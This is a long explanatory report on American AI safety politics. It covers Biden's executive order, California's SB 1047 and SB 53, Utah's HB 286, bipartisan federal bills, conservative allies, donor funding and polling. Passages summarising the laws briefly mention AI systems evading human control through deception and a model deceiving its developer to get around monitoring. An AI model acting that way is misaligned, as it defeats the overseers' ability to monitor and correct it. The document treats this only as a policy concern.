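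The conflicts of interest differ in kind. An investor who enters government may already own part of a company whose value his decisions will affect, whereas Kelly and Chhabra could at most have hoped for a job. Matheny's and Buchanan's former employer depended on a donor with a stake in Anthropic, which is a real tie but less direct than owning the stake. It is harder to compare where officials go after leaving government, because Biden's whole staff had to find new jobs in January 2025 and most of Trump's staff have not yet had to do so.

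## Do AI safety proposals follow the Democratic Party's agenda?

AI safety proposals mostly don't follow the Democratic Party's agenda. Democrats are generally more willing than Republicans to regulate AI, but the rules that safety advocates want have divided both parties. Leading Democrats helped defeat the movement's most ambitious state bill, in California in 2024, and five of six prominent federal proposals in autumn 2026 had backers from both parties. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order included both the safety and Democratic agendas, which helps explain why many Republicans came to see them as one.

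### Two agendas in one order

Biden's order of 30 October 2023 ran to almost 20,000 words, but only a small part of it dealt with frontier developers. That part covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, about five times what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4, then its most advanced model. A company training such a model had to tell the Commerce Department about the project, its protections against theft, and the results of any "red-team" tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

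The order did not require these companies to run tests or let officials stop a release. Its definition of a dangerous model mentioned biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and the evasion of human control through deception. These are concerns of the AI safety movement, and RAND's recommendations had helped put them in the definition.

The provisions on civil rights and labour had other advocates and dealt with problems that have little to do with whether a model can help someone make a virus. The order told the Justice Department to coordinate enforcement against discrimination by algorithms, the housing department to issue guidance on software that screens tenants, and the Labor Department to write principles for employers who use AI to manage or monitor their staff. Civil rights groups and unions had worked on these problems for years, and the Biden White House had set out many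 of their ideas in its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, published about two months before ChatGPT.

Putting everything in one document made it easy to reject it all together. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's order because it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. A conservative could reasonably describe the equity provisions that way, but the description doesn't fit a duty to report weapons tests. After revoking the order, Trump issued an AI action plan in July 2025 that treated the two parts differently. It told NIST to remove references to diversity, misinformation and climate change from its guidance on AI risk, but called for government evaluation of frontier models for weapons and cyber risks. It also called for screening of orders for synthetic DNA, another idea in Biden's order. Trump therefore kept some of the safety provisions, but not the mandatory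 reports.

### What did Biden officials tell Marc Andreessen?

Andreessen has described plans much more drastic than anything in the order. In interviews with Joe Rogan and Bari Weiss soon after the 2024 election, he said that he and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, had met senior Biden officials in Washington that May. According to Andreessen, the officials told them not to fund AI startups, because two or three large companies would build the technology under close government control, and the government would protect them from competition. He said that when he objected that the mathematics behind AI was already public, they replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same with this mathematics. He says the meetings helped persuade him to support Trump.

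Andreessen did not name the officials, and none is known to have confirmed his account in public. Horowitz was there, but he is hardly an independent witness, since both men stood to lose a great deal from a policy against startups. The remark about physics is still believable. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons was secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen. An official might well have used this as an analogy, but that would not mean the government planned to use such a power again.

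The administration's documents are evidence against such a plan. In his order, Biden told agencies to promote competition in AI and help small developers. In July 2024, two months after the meetings, the Commerce Department published a report on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Confining AI to three companies would have required restricting these models, but the department found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended that the government monitor the risks instead.

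The strongest written evidence for Andreessen's claim is a rule from Biden's last full week in office, which limited exports of advanced chips to most countries and gave large American cloud companies easier terms than small ones. It also put export controls on the most advanced closed models. The rule would have given big companies an advantage in foreign markets, but it did not stop anyone from founding an AI company in the United States. Trump's administration dropped it in May 2025.

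Even an accurate account would be weak evidence of what most safety groups wanted, which was testing and disclosure rather than a protected cartel. Some researchers in the field, however, have proposed a single government-led project because they think a race among many developers is more dangerous. The licensing that RAND's staff promoted in 2023 could also have reduced the number of developers, but Biden's order left it out.

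### California's Democrats reject a safety bill

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a lobbying group that works on catastrophic risk, was one of its official sponsors. The final bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and exceeded the computing threshold in Biden's order. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors every year, report safety incidents within 72 hours, and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. If a developer broke these rules and harm followed, the state's attorney general could have sued.

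The state senate passed an early version of the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. But by August, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm opposed the bill, as did some of the most powerful Democrats in the state. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Eight California Democrats in Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it if it reached him. One was Zoe Lofgren, who had also questioned the partnership between NIST and RAND. She complained that the bill concentrated on hypothetical extinction and extreme misuse while doing little about usual Democratic priorities such as discrimination, misinformation, deepfakes and lost jobs.

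Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that regulating models by their size and cost would give the public a false sense of security, because a small model in a hospital or power grid might be more dangerous than a large one answering harmless questions. In the same month he signed 17 other bills on generative AI, including several on deepfakes. Elon Musk, who had endorsed Trump that July, publicly supported SB 1047.

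The bill's author and most of the legislators who voted for it were Democrats, but this is weak evidence of a party project because Democrats held about three quarters of the seats in both houses and so supply most of the votes for any Californian law. The opposition from other Democrats is more informative, although loyalty to a local industry probably explains part of it. Pelosi represented San Francisco, and several of the eight House members came from in or near Silicon Valley. Even so, it is hard to see why senior Democrats would have killed the movement's main bill five weeks before a presidential election if the national party had regarded AI safety as its own cause.

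After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom Anthropic later hired. The group emphasised transparency, and Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, with the same emphasis. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. It protects employees who report dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. But it doesn't require audits or a shutdown capability, and it doesn't prohibit the release of a dangerous model. In December 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul, another Democrat, signed her state's safety law only after its sponsors agreed to bring it closer to SB 53.

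### Critics on the left

Some progressives reject the movement's priorities altogether. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru and three colleagues with whom she had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known critique of language models, replied that the letter focused on imaginary future minds and ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced effective altruism and related ideas back to twentieth-century eugenics.

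Their practical argument, which critics of the Horizon fellows also made, is that talk of extinction distracts politicians from present harms. This depends on whether concern about one kind of harm displaces concern about the other. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about them, but remained just as worried about bias and misinformation. That is good evidence about the public, but it is less useful for judging legislators, who have to choose which bills get a hearing.

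Investors among the party's donors have a different complaint. The Democratic donor who told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists hold "crazy" beliefs also dismissed their claims about AI safety as "bullshit". The donor has a stake in an AI company, so the remark may reflect business interests more than party. It is one anonymous opinion, but it resembles what Republican investors say, which suggests that financial interests divide opinion on AI safety at least as much as party does.

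Other progressives have moved closer to the AI safety movement. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who caucuses with Senate Democrats, wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Most safety groups ask for considerably less.

### Chips for China, and a vote of 99 to 1

Controls on selling AI chips to China appeal to many safety advocates and to Republicans worried about China's army. The advocates want to reduce the number of developers racing to build dangerous systems, or to keep the lead with countries they consider more cautious. The Biden administration imposed the main restrictions in October 2022, but they built on Trump's first-term measures against Huawei, the Chinese technology company.

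The strongest resistance later came from within Trump's second administration. In December 2025 it decided to let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful chip, to Chinese buyers. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, then introduced a bill to let Congress review and block such sales. His committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, although it would have limited a Republican president.

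Safety advocates often cite another lopsided vote as proof that their cause is bipartisan. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into Trump's tax and spending bill. In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote it so that states would risk losing some federal broadband money if they regulated AI. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with him, with exceptions for child safety and for musicians' voices and likenesses. She then abandoned the deal because she thought the exceptions were too weak. On 1 July she offered an amendment to remove the ban, and the Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

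The vote shows that Republican opposition was strong enough to defeat this ban. Seventeen Republican governors had written against it, and Blackburn wanted to protect a Tennessee law that country musicians had asked for. But the vote is not evidence that 99 senators wanted to regulate frontier AI, because some were defending states' rights and others wanted to protect children or broadband funding. None of these positions requires a belief in catastrophic risk. The margin also exaggerates the opposition. Once the deal had collapsed and the ban was sure to fail, its supporters gained nothing by defending it, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

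In September 2026, Cruz was still insisting that any federal standard must deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The 1 July vote is good evidence against the claim that only Democrats want states to be able to regulate AI, but it does little to show support for any particular safety rule.

### Who sponsors the federal bills?

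The bills before Congress in 2026 are a more direct test because they deal with advanced AI itself. The most prominent are below, each with its lead sponsor or negotiator named first.

| Proposal | Backers | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (House) | Obernolte (R), Franklin (R), Trahan (D) and three others | Require risk plans, independent audits and incident reports | Introduced July 2026 |
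| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Senate) | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) and one other Republican | Require testing by the Energy Department before release | In committee since September 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act (Senate) | Durbin (D), Hawley (R) | Let people sue AI companies under product liability law | Introduced September 2025 |
| "Kill switch" bill (House) | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Require a means of shutting models down, and let Homeland Security order it | No floor vote by mid-September 2026 |
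| Catastrophic-risk draft (Senate) | Klobuchar (D), Cruz (R), Thune (R) | Make developers take precautions against catastrophe, and let the government block some releases | Talks stalled September 2026 |
| AI Safety Board bill (Senate) | Warner (D), Schatz (D) | Create a board that sets binding standards and sees models 45 days before release | Cruz blocked it, September 2026 |

The FRONTIER Act is the broadest of them. It grew out of a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that get stricter as developers get larger. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said the bill focuses on only a "handful" of companies. His argument for sparing small companies addresses the worry about startups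 that Sacks had raised against Anthropic.

Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The main dispute was over its three-year preemption of state laws on AI development. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that this made it unpopular with some safety advocates and some Democrats. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, nevertheless cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI.

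Josh Hawley's evaluation bill is tougher on developers. It would make testing compulsory for any system above a set amount of computing power, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill also makes it harder to identify Democratic policy by its vocabulary. Hawley is a Republican from Missouri, but his bill combines catastrophic risk with workers' interests, much as Biden's order did. The programme would track AI's effects on civil liberties and "labor protections" as well as national security, according to his office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025).

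The Senate draft came closest to a deal between party leaders. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was a large part of the motivation, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (IAPP, 2026). Negotiators discussed a "duty of care", a legal obligation on developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the government would have to involve federal courts to block a model. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). On 10 September the senators hoped to introduce it within days. By the 29th, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the Minnesota Democrat working with him, had both said there would be no committee action before the election, according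 to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

That same day Mark Warner of Virginia asked the Senate to pass the AI Safety Board bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Cruz objected. The bill's sponsors were all Democrats, but Cruz said he shared the concerns about safety. He wanted a role for independent judges and thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power. He and Warner disagreed more about who should decide whether a model is safe, and what happens to state laws, than about whether the government should act.

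Bipartisan sponsorship makes Congress look more united than it is. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, notes that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so sponsors have good reason to recruit a partner from the other party. One partner's support doesn't mean the rest of the party agrees. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists only two cosponsors for Hawley's evaluation bill. Votes would be better evidence, but there are hardly any. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills of various kinds in the summer of 2026, and that none had reached the floor by 17 September. Speaker Mike Johnson, who controls the House schedule, said the companies "can self-regulate".

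The parties therefore do differ. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, concludes that Democrats generally favour stricter regulation, though both parties are divided. Safety advocates are closer to the Democrats on some disputed points. In a letter to the Senate dated 16 September, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they asked for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to add stricter rules. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, also wants independent testing and opposes letting a weak federal standard preempt state rules. The letter's signers included the conservative Institute for Family Studies, but also several groups that usually side with Democrats, such as Public Citizen and Common Cause.

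This agreement is unsurprising because AI safety advocates want an industry regulated, and Democrats are usually more willing than Republicans to regulate industries. Environmental and consumer groups agree with Democrats for the same reason. But Democrats had no common plan for safety groups to follow. Trahan would suspend state laws that Cantwell wants to protect, Warner wants a federal board, and Sanders wants to pause advanced AI.

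## Which conservatives want rules for the most powerful AI systems?

The Republican senator Josh Hawley wants the government to test frontier AI before companies release it. The right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck have called for a ban on superintelligence. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wrote a safety bill much like California's, and the White House pressed him to drop it. All four want rules to prevent catastrophe. Many other conservatives want narrower rules, usually to protect children who use chatbots, and some simply dislike technology companies. Critics of the AI safety movement reply that it has few conservative allies, or that the movement's own donors fund them.

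### Fear of losing control

Hawley's evaluation bill would bar companies from selling an advanced model until it met federal safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). That is stricter than Biden's executive order or California's SB 53. A memo on the bill, quoted in Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025), gives "loss-of-control scenarios and weaponization by adversaries" as examples of what the programme would study.

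Hawley has reasons besides protecting workers. His bill also treats damage to competition as a harm, according to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine. When he introduced it, he complained that the risks of Big Tech's products "continue to grow unchecked and underreported", according to his office. That autumn he also proposed banning AI companions for minors and making large employers report layoffs caused by AI. He has been in conflict with technology companies since at least 2017, when he opened an investigation of Google as Missouri's attorney general. But dislike of Google alone would not explain testing models for loss of control, and Hawley has wanted federal oversight of advanced AI since 2023, when he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed licensing it.

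Bannon, who ran the last months of Trump's 2016 campaign, objects to AI mainly as a form of transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to go beyond human limits, for instance by merging with machines. Joe Allen has been the transhumanism editor of Bannon's programme, *War Room*, since 2021, and Bannon wrote the foreword to Allen's book *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity* (2023). Both men see the builders of AI as an elite that wants to replace ordinary people, so their fear of the technology is hard to separate from their anger at the companies.

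In October 2025 Bannon and Beck signed a statement that asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until science could make it safe and the public wanted it. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, organised the statement. Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) reports that the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. The statement made only this demand, so it is good evidence of what the signers want. They were asking for far more than Anthropic was at the time.

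Some evangelical leaders make a similar distinction. In May 2025 the pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez urged Trump to develop AI that cures diseases, but not machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control.

Chris Stewart, a Republican who represented Utah in Congress until 2023, leads the Public First network with Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman. The network includes a Republican super PAC, Defending Our Values. Stewart and Carson want developers to disclose more about their models, and they want rules against AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. Deseret News' *The national AI policy showdown is being decided in Utah's backyard* (2026) reported that Public First and its rival Leading the Future had together put $1.3 million into Utah's congressional primaries.

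### Children, work and belief

Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee senator who led the successful effort to remove the ban on state AI laws, took up AI regulation out of concern for children and musicians. She co-wrote the Kids Online Safety Act in 2022. In December 2025 she published an outline for a national AI law, named after Trump, which she said would protect children, creators, conservatives and communities. It would override many state laws and require developers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm to users. It would also require frontier developers to manage catastrophic risks, so she supports rules for the most powerful systems, though she talks about them less than Hawley does.

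The AI "bill of rights" that Ron DeSantis proposed for Florida that month would give parents control over children's use of chatbots, keep AI from acting as a licensed therapist, and let local governments refuse data centres, but none of these measures would require anyone to test a frontier model. Spencer Cox, Utah's governor, has mostly defended his state's right to make its own rules. He told a Politico summit in February 2026 that states should lead on AI policy, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026), a position that doesn't depend on believing that AI might kill people.

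The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that promotes marriage and family life, came to the issue through concern about harm to children. In 2022 it proposed state laws to protect teenagers from social media. It also signed the September 2026 letter to the Senate on frontier AI, which covered much more than child safety.

Religious conservatives believe God gave human beings a special status, and they object to companies or courts treating machines as persons, even if no one is hurt. In 2019 the Southern Baptist Convention's policy arm published a statement of principles, signed by dozens of evangelical leaders, that rejected giving AI the worth or dignity of a human being. In 2024 Utah passed a law that bans legal personhood for AI, as well as for plants, weather and bodies of water.

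FLI tried to get people with all these concerns to agree on one text. It invited about 90 people to a Marriott in New Orleans in January 2026 without telling them who else was coming. Church leaders and conservative academics sat next to union representatives, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), which reprints the opening of a Verge article. Attack of the Fanboy, a gaming site, reports that Moore's Congress of Christian Leaders took part. Allen, by then a senior fellow at an advocacy group called Humans First, also spoke in favor of the result.

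*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) came out in March and has more than 900 individual signers, including Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. One of its 33 principles would prohibit superintelligence on much the same terms as the October statement, and another would require an off-switch for powerful systems. The declaration also defends families and faith communities and rules out legal personhood for AI. In its September 2026 memo, the White House accused effective altruists of wanting civil rights for "digital minds", but the declaration, the movement's best-known joint statement with conservatives, rejects the idea.

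The declaration doesn't read like a Democratic platform. The AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation, supported its spirit but issued a separate statement asking for stronger collective bargaining and worker training, which the declaration leaves out. However, a declaration with 33 principles is weaker evidence of anyone's views than a statement with one, because people may sign for a few items and tolerate the rest. FLI's Ben Cumming boasted that AI was the only issue that united "Steve Bannon and Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck, and Bernie Sanders". The Philadelphia Inquirer, which quotes him, adds that the new allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears.

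### Doug Fiefia's bill

Fiefia is the son of immigrants from Tonga and used to manage sales teams at Google and the software company Workday. He joined the Utah House as a Republican in January 2025. In his first year he wrote a law that lets people move their data and contacts between social media services, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He introduced HB 286, the AI Transparency Act, for the 2026 session.

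Like SB 53, the bill applied its main duties to developers that had trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and had $500 million in annual revenue. These companies would have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) defines such a risk as a foreseeable one that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The harm could come about in three ways:

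- The model helps someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Companies would have had 15 days to report a safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to tell the police or another safety agency if someone was in imminent danger. Reportable incidents included a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happened outside a test and raised the risk of catastrophe. Every three months, companies would have had to summarise the dangers of the models they used internally, which the public might not know existed. Fines would have been up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

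HB 286 differed from the California law mainly in its protections for children. It would have required a separate child protection plan from companies whose chatbots had at least a million monthly users and were likely to attract minors. Fiefia relied heavily on this part in arguing for the bill. On the House floor, he told the story of a teenager named Adam who had killed himself after using a chatbot. "This was preventable," he said, according to Utah Public Radio (2026), and he blamed a company for rushing its product out to beat a competitor. In his launch announcement, he also said the bill would guard against "the most severe risks" from advanced AI, according to Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*.

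A House committee approved the bill unanimously. On 12 February the White House sent Utah's leaders a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called the proposal "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that White House officials had already spent two weeks privately urging Fiefia not to proceed. They suggested no changes that would make the bill acceptable, and a source said one official had told Fiefia that nothing he did would make the official happy. Fiefia said publicly that he appreciated the White House's engagement and hoped to find common ground.

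Casey Snider, the Republican majority leader in the House, then moved to "circle" the bill, which in Utah means putting it on hold, and the House never held a final vote. Meanwhile, a bill about companion chatbots, which simulate relationships with their users, passed the House and went on to the Senate, according to Route Fifty's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (2026). The White House had not mentioned the chatbot bill in its memo. These facts suggest that the administration objected more to state rules on frontier developers than to protecting children.

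The episode embarrassed conservatives who had defended Trump's order of December 2025, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order named only Colorado, and its supporters had presented it as a defence against blue states. An opinion article in Deseret News (2026) complained that the White House had broken its compromise with red-state lawmakers by making Utah its first major target. *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), a commentary in the conservative Washington Examiner, emphasised that the bill created no new agency and did not tell companies how to design their products.

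In June, Fiefia joined 202 other state lawmakers, from 42 states, in a letter opposing a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws. Later that month he beat Dan McCay, a sitting Republican state senator, by 69.5% to 30.5%. During the campaign he attacked the money that AI super PACs and "tech oligarchs" were putting into elections, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*.

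Defying the White House on AI plainly did not ruin Fiefia with Republican primary voters, the people most likely to punish him for it. But the primary was not a referendum on frontier AI. Ballard (2026) reports in *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary* that anger about data centres helped defeat Adams, the president of the Utah Senate, the same night. Some of the same mood may have hurt McCay.

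Fiefia won the seat in November with about 55% of the vote in preliminary results. Afterwards he listed affordability, parental rights, the problems of rapid growth and protecting children online among his priorities. "Parents shouldn't have to fight billion-dollar companies alone to protect their children," he told KSL in *From Tonga to Utah's Capitol*. He has said he will keep working on AI in the state Senate, but Congress could limit what he can do. As introduced, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would stop states from setting their own requirements for developers to publish risk plans, undergo audits or report incidents. Fiefia could then keep his child protection plan but lose most of the rest. But according to a summary that the Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published on 19 November, the bill would let state laws stand if they are more protective.

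Utah's HB 286 closely resembled SB 53, which David Sacks had connected with "Woke AI" and blue states. Outside experts and child safety groups helped its Republican sponsor, Fiefia, write the bill, and a critic could say the resemblance shows the safety lobby at work in Utah. But all the Republicans on the committee voted for it, and they evidently saw nothing especially Democratic in making companies plan for a catastrophe.

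### Few in number, or paid for?

In Washington, conservatives who want rules on catastrophic risk are a minority. Hawley's evaluation bill has only one Republican cosponsor. Support is greater in the states, where Axios found Republican lawmakers around the country pursuing transparency measures like Fiefia's.

The number also depends on whether one counts people who are mainly angry at the industry. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) treats "MAGA Populists" and the AI safety movement as separate groups. This distinction seems right for a voter who opposes a data centre because it will use too much water, but it is harder to apply to Bannon, a populist who has also signed a call to ban superintelligence.

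The claim about money is partly true. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation* records two grants to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre technology think tank. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna give most of their money through their foundation, Good Ventures. Longterm Wiki's *General Support* lists a third grant to the think tank, from Jaan Tallinn. The Future of Life Institute's *Institute for Family Studies* (2026) and *2025 Grants* list its gifts to conservative and religious projects.

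| Recipient | Source of the money | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation for American Innovation | Open Philanthropy | June 2023 | $552,500 | AI safety research and advocacy |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Jaan Tallinn | 2023 | $189,000 | General support |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Good Ventures | July 2024 | $423,500 | "Exit grant" for the same work |
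| Institute for Family Studies | FLI | 2025 | $550,000 | "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project |
| Organized Intelligence, a faith-based group in Utah | FLI | 2025 | Not listed | Ethical and spiritual questions about AI |

Safety donors have therefore funded some of the conservative organisations that support their cause. They have also helped less directly. FLI hosted the New Orleans meeting, and in 2025 it gave money to HITRECORD, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt's production company, for films and other material about AI risk. In January 2026 Gordon-Levitt testified for Fiefia's bill. The grant was for informing the public, not for testimony, but it meant that a prominent witness for a Republican bill had a financial connection to a safety group.

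The timing often suggests that grants did not create these opinions. The Southern Baptists issued their statement in 2019, Allen started at *War Room* in 2021, and Beck was warning his audience about superintelligence before ChatGPT existed. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI safety in May 2023, the month before Open Philanthropy's first grant to the foundation, though grant applications take time and the two organizations may already have been in contact. The Institute for Family Studies was concerned about children and technology long before FLI paid for its AI project, but its concern with frontier AI is harder to separate from the grant. Stewart's advocacy is also harder to separate from funding, because he does it through a network that Anthropic largely funds.

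FLI's list of 2025 grants includes none to Bannon, Beck or Humans First, but the list is only a selection. FLI's money is not obviously Democratic either. Its early backers were Tallinn and Elon Musk, and most of its wealth came from cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin donated in 2021. The donors who stopped funding the Foundation for American Innovation were Moskovitz and Tuna, whose political money goes to Democrats.

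An exit grant is a last payment that gives an organisation time to find other donors. Good Ventures gave no reason for this one. But four months later Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, posting as lukeprog (2024) in *lukeprog's Quick takes*, said Good Ventures had indicated it was not the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He said Open Philanthropy was recommending such work to other donors instead, and that the work was urgent because most people in the field were left of centre.

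This is some of the best evidence for the accusation. If the movement's largest donor refuses to fund conservative advocacy, groups have a financial reason to avoid it, whatever their own politics. Oliver Habryka, who runs a nonprofit that had lost Good Ventures funding, argued in reply that the policy created "a large negative incentive" for people considering working with the right. He also doubted that other donors could make up the difference. Muehlhauser answered that millions of dollars were available and that his team had found few conservative proposals worth funding, despite years of looking. He added that Good Ventures still supported groups that worked with Republicans, including the Horizon fellows. Both could be right, since few conservatives would apply if they believed they had little chance of getting funded.

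Despite the restriction, Open Philanthropy could search for conservative advocates and send them to other donors, which a party directing the movement would hardly have allowed. By October 2025 Good Ventures was also willing to consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case. Still, a household with strong Democratic loyalties did limit the work its money could fund on the right in the years when Republicans were forming their opinions about AI.

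### The conservative case against such rules

Conservatives' most common objection is that China will not slow down with America. Douglas Andrews, in The Patriot Post's *What’s Behind the Sudden AI Shriek-Fest?* (2026), ridicules the idea that Beijing would honour an AI treaty, and quotes Sacks saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify". This is a serious argument against a treaty, and against the ban that Bannon and Beck want. A country that stopped alone could lose its lead to a government less interested in safety, and finding out what a rival is training in a data centre is much harder than counting missiles. The argument is much weaker against HB 286, which would have let a company release any model once it had published a summary of the risks.

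Other objections apply to milder rules too. Hawley's bill would let a federal department keep a product off the market, and conservatives have long worried about how officials use such powers. A Republican who trusts the current energy secretary has to consider who might hold the job after the next election. Someone who believes Marc Andreessen's account of his meetings with Biden's officials has even more reason to worry. State laws avoid that concentration of power, but they raise Sriram Krishnan's worry about California again, and fifty different sets of rules would be expensive to follow. Disclosure requirements can also become mere paperwork. HB 286 would have let companies set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so a careless developer might have published an impressive plan and changed very little.

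Andrews also complains that nobody explains how these systems would destroy humanity. Advocates have described several ways this could happen, but he has a point about the more extreme scenarios, which rest on judgements about machines that don't exist yet. That uncertainty is a better reason to doubt a ban than to oppose incident reports, which would help show whether the danger is real.

He is less persuasive about motive. He says Democrats took up the subject in September 2026 because they feared failing to win back the House, and he quotes Kamala Harris calling for American leadership on AI before she called for a slowdown. Some of them may well have been opportunists, but if Democrats came to AI safety only that autumn, they cannot have been running the movement for the previous decade. When they took it up, Hawley's bill was almost a year old and the White House had already stopped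 Fiefia's.

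## Do Republican and Democratic voters disagree about AI risk?

Republican and Democratic voters disagree about AI much less than their leaders do. Large majorities in both parties want safety rules and human control. Democrats are more worried about catastrophe and more willing to slow development, and the parties are furthest apart when a poll question names Donald Trump. Pollsters and reporters often lump together fear of catastrophe, support for regulation and trust in politicians, though a person can want strict rules and still doubt that AI will kill anyone.

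### Fear of catastrophe

Politico published the best-known recent poll on 16 September 2026. The London firm Public First, which is not the American political network of that name, surveyed 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, a total of 63%. Majorities of both candidates' 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk, with 70% of Kamala Harris's and 60% of Trump's. The ten-point gap is modest but unlikely to be due to chance, because the sample probably included about 650 of each.

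"Moderate" is a vague word, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% might well choose it. With stricter wording, fewer people express worry and the gap between the parties is wider. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious" in a poll for *The Economist* from 18 to 21 September.

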